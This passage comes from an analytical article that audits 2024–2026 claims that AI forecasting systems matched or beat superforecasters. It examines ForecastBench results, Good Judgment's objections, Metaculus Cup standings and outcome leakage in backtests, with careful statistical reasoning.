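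In the original results, the superforecasters beat the best language model (p < 0.001), while the leading models did only about as well as the median member of the public. This finding needed no difficulty adjustment, but one weakness is that the researchers scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the crowd's latest forecast instead of an outcome.

By August 2026, 57 market questions and 521 dataset forecasts from the round had resolved. The dataset forecasts came from at most 110 separate questions. Because the two types have equal weight in the overall score, each market question counts about nine times as much as each dataset forecast.

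### What the institute claimed in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The announcement contained three claims, and the evidence for each differs.

The main claim was that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. The superforecasters were still in the top row of the table that the institute posted, which de Neufville reproduces. For each system, the institute tested the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as they were. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the p-values show how far behind each system was:

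| System | One-sided p-value | Standard errors behind the superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 | 1.1 |

Cassi's result is a near tie. The other three results are weak evidence that those systems were slightly worse, and they don't show equality. If a system were truly one standard error behind, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

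The second claim was that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time any AI had done so. An anonymous entry also ranked above them. In Dominus's August figures, Cassi's average adjusted score was 0.0047 better than the superforecasters', but the two 95% intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference. The true gap could plausibly be anything from a Cassi lead of 0.029 to a superforecaster lead of 0.020.

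Third, the institute said that many AI systems probably outperform superforecasters on dataset questions, citing 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard. An entry can appear there about ten days after submission, when only its one-week forecasts have resolved. The 17 entries also came from fewer than 17 independent teams, since the top three were all from one company, Torchcast. Even so, one lucky entry can't explain why 17 ranked above the superforecasters.

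The institute reasonably cautioned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, that the statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and that results could shift as more questions resolve. It also said that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, so the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### The claim under audit

The comparison fails the second step because Cassi's system and the superforecasters shared no questions and forecast about two years apart. It therefore depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. That adjustment is more reliable for market questions, where prices link the two periods, than for dataset questions, where a chain of older AI models links them.

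The result also depends on the mix of questions. Cassi's system was ahead on market questions but slightly behind overall, so it must have been behind on dataset questions, where other AI systems led. Combining the two headlines to claim that AI was ahead on both types would compare the superforecasters with a composite of the best system for each type, which nobody had entered. The human results also come from a single date, so they can't show how the comparison would change between calm and turbulent periods.

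ForecastBench prevents leakage much better than the tests behind most earlier claims of parity. All its questions are about future events, so an AI system can't find the answers online or remember them from training.

The last step is to count the AI entries. Dominus found 527 with enough resolved market questions to test. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Suppose 20 systems are all truly one standard error worse than the superforecasters. About half of the variance in each system's measured gap comes from luck in the superforecasters' score, which is the same for all 20. If the rest is independent, the best of the 20 will on average appear 0.3 standard errors better than the superforecasters. The real effect is smaller because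 AI entries answer many of the same questions and so share some of their luck.

Cassi probably wasn't just lucky, because it has also done well elsewhere. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, its bot came sixth out of 173 in a Metaculus tournament, and it was fourth in the summer Metaculus Cup when de Neufville checked on 20 August.

### Good Judgment's objections and the replies to them

Good Judgment published its reply, *Not So Fast*, on 24 July. The company would lose business if buyers thought a cheap AI system was as good as its superforecasters, but its objections still deserve an answer on their merits.

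Its main complaint is that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a human baseline that hasn't been updated since 2024. In the institute's defence, forecasts don't become less accurate with age, and the superforecasters' score relative to the market hardly changes. But people may have improved since then. De Neufville reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. The July result therefore compares the AI systems of 2026 with superforecasters who worked in 2024, when AI tools were much worse, and doesn't show how AI compares with superforecasters who use it today.

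Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and with little updating. Experiments by the Good Judgment Project found that teams consistently outperform individuals. Good Judgment's smallest commissions use at least 16 superforecasters per question, compared with about eight in ForecastBench, and let them revise their forecasts. The extra people alone would probably make little difference. In the earlier example, where each expert's own mistakes add 0.02 to the score, going from eight people to 16 improves the average forecast's score by only about 0.001. Discussion could help more, because it can correct mistakes that everyone shares.

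The human standard already benefits from combining forecasts. A reader of the 2025 ForecastBench post by Bastani and colleagues complained that it compared a single language model with the median of a crowd, which favours the people. This complaint doesn't apply to Cassi's system, which combines several models. The best answer to Good Judgment comes from Metaculus, where Wilson found the Pros almost level with the bot team in 2026, although the Pros can see and discuss one another's forecasts. In its July reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin", but Metaculus later published much closer results for spring and summer.

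The objection about question types mainly limits the claim rather than refuting it. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, often need a range of values instead of a yes or no, and need help deciding what to ask. ForecastBench tests little of this. The institute can reply that its headline was about ForecastBench, and that AI systems now do well on the market questions too. Good Judgment says it hasn't found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, but it calls the sample small and gives no scores. Matched forecasts from that work, if published, would be much stronger evidence.

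Good Judgment's point about disclosed data sources is different from leakage, though the two are easy to confuse. Developers now know which databases supply the dataset questions and how ForecastBench words them, whereas the format was new to the superforecasters in 2024. Knowing that a question will come from a database of conflict events doesn't reveal next month's figures, but it lets a developer download the whole series, calculate past rates of change for every country and test the system on thousands of similar questions. The institute could fairly say that this is good forecasting practice and open to anyone. But the resulting score measures how well a system does on a familiar test, and the system may do worse on data its developer didn't prepare for.

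Good Judgment also says that nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or reuse market prices. That remains true of outside entries, since their developers don't publish the prompts. Reusing market prices wouldn't undermine a claim that is only about accuracy.

### The new superforecaster round

By early December 2026, the institute did not appear to have published results from the superforecaster round it had planned for autumn. It also planned to update the dataset questions and add questions that ask for quantiles.

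A single new round may not settle the dispute. Suppose the paired score differences between the AI system and the superforecasters have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the two are equally good, it would take about 1,050 independent questions to have an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval for the mean difference falls within 0.01 of zero. With 200 questions, the same chance requires a margin of about 0.023, which is wider than the 0.020 gap that Bastani and colleagues reported between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in 2025, when everyone agreed that the superforecasters were ahead.

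Good Judgment predicts that another round like the last one would only "reset the clock". It proposes a continuing contest with updates, several question formats and time horizons, and topics nominated by public and private decision-makers. This would address most of Good Judgment's objections. The contest would be even more informative if some superforecasters worked alone and others worked in teams on the same questions, so that readers could see which group the AI systems had matched.

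### How outcomes leak into tests on past events

Many earlier claims came from backtests on past events. These are quick and cheap, but the outcome can reach the system in several ways.

The outcome of a forecasting question may be in a model's training data even if the event came after the model's stated cutoff. Karger and colleagues warn that published cutoffs may be inaccurate and that later training can add newer knowledge.

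Search is harder to control. A page dated before the event may have been edited afterwards, or the search engine may have its date wrong. Even when every page is unedited and correctly dated, today's search rankings reflect which pages turned out to matter. Suppose a system searches for news about a regional bank, using only pages from before March 2023. An obscure warning about the bank's losses may come first because thousands of people linked to it after the bank failed. A forecaster at the time might have had to read hundreds of pages to find it.

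The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a developer in 2026 collects questions from 2024 about whether events will happen by 2030, and keeps only those that have resolved, "yes" answers will be heavily overrepresented, as they are when scores are calculated before the deadline. A system tuned on these questions will learn to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Questions that a language model writes from later news articles have a similar problem. An article about a minister's resignation suggests a question about whether that minister will resign, but the many ministers who stayed in office rarely prompt such a question.

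A small leak of answers can decide a close comparison. If people score 0.111 and an AI system of equal skill already knows the answers to 3% of the questions, the system's score improves to about 0.108.

### Earlier claims of parity

In 2025, Alur and colleagues reported that their AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters, and described it as the first work that "verifiably achieves expert-level forecasting at scale". They built a system to detect leakage, found problems in 1.65% of search results, and concluded that their main findings were sound. But a forecast can draw on many search results. If a forecaster read 20 for each question and the leaks were spread at random, about 28% of questions would have at least one leak, although many leaks would not reveal the answer.

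The gap was also far too small to show which forecast better. Detecting a true difference of 0.003 would take about 8,700 independent questions, under the same assumption about paired differences as before. The system was tested on two ForecastBench rounds, but superforecasters took part in only one, so a careful reader would check that both averages cover the same questions. Alur and colleagues claimed only that the system matched superforecasters. They also ran a live test, which rules out leakage, but it compared the system with markets instead of superforecasters. It covered only 64 markets, which they said was too few to tell whether the system or the markets forecast better.

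Claims from 2024 were weaker. Karger and colleagues describe a study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the combined forecasts of 12 language models rivalled those of a human crowd in a tournament. The tournament had few questions, so either group could have been substantially more accurate without the results showing it.

The same year, Phan and colleagues announced a forecasting bot called 539. It scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. The bot's score included Platt scaling, a correction that multiplies a forecast's log odds by one constant and adds another, usually to move forecasts further from 50%. For example, multiplying the log odds by 1.5 turns 70% into 78%. Without the correction, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, whose forecasts were not corrected. Reliably detecting a lead of 0.0018 would take about 24,000 independent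 questions. Critics pointed to possible leakage through search, and Danny Halawi, a co-author of the ForecastBench paper, reported informally that the result did not hold on a different set of questions.

Despite these failures, the developers may still have been right about where the technology was heading. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench human standard by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). AI systems were close to that standard by July.

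### The Metaculus Cup

Open contests avoid leakage because their questions are about the future. AI systems have risen quickly in the rankings of the best known contest, the Metaculus Cup. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) reproduces a news report on the two 2025 contests in the table below. The spring 2026 result comes from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and the August standings come from de Neufville.

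| Contest | Highest-placed AI system | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Cup reported in June 2025 | Metaculus's own bot, using OpenAI's o1 | 25th |
| Summer 2025 | Mantic | 8th of 549 |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen | 3rd |
| Summer 2026, standings on 20 August | Laertes | 1st |

This is good evidence of progress, but the ranking of the leaders is mostly noise. On 20 August, Laertes was first with 661 points and a human, benshindel, was second with 621. Mantic's bot was fifth with 533. In Metaculus's spring contest between Pros and bots, the difference between the two teams' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. At that rate, the difference between two forecasters' totals over 50 questions would have a standard deviation of about 127 points from luck alone. That is about three times Laertes's lead over benshindel and about the same as the gap between first and fifth.

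The top of the ranking also changed considerably between seasons. Astral Codex Ten found that two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer. One of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th.

The Cup is also an imperfect test of AI against expert people. Wilson (2025) pointed out that the contest had only about 60 questions and that most entrants were amateurs. A bot can also gain points by running around the clock, which lets it answer more questions and update its forecasts more often. According to Metaculus (2026), the autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no final result yet.

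### Profits and wins against markets

Trading profits are even harder to interpret. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of one AI forecasting company said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If so, the system found mispriced markets, but it could choose among thousands and bet only where it saw an advantage. People with equal judgement might have earned far less because they couldn't check as many markets. Successful founders are also more likely than unsuccessful ones to talk about their returns.

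The audit applies equally to claims about people. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races and Polymarket scored 0.101. The comparison used the same races and the forecasts from the same day, 2 November, so it passes the second step. (The scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters would have led either way.)

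However, no AI system took part, and about four-fifths of the lead came from four races: Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. In each, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. A national swing could have decided all four, so they provide much less evidence than four independent questions would.

### Which claims the evidence supports

By December 2026, the evidence supported some claims about AI forecasters much better than others.

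| Claim | Judgement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The best AI systems forecast better than ordinary members of the public | Well supported | Models matched the public's median on ForecastBench in 2024 and have improved greatly since |
| The best AI systems are about as accurate as the median of several superforecasters working alone | Probably true, within an uncertain margin | ForecastBench in July 2026, with support from Metaculus |
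| Some AI systems beat superforecasters on short-range questions from known data series | Likely | 17 entries on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard |
| AI systems beat the best human teams | Not shown | The Pros had a small, non-significant lead in both 2026 contests |
| AI systems beat market prices in general | Not shown | No ForecastBench entry had a significant lead after correction for the number tested |

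Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The evidence supports "equal" fairly well, but a few first places aren't enough to show that AI forecasters generally beat top human forecasters. According to an earlier assessment on Astral Codex Ten, the best bots and the best people were too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. Preseen's bot had recently beaten every human in a Metaculus contest on financial questions, which fits that assessment but is only one contest.

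These judgements do not cover conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. The institute is working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.
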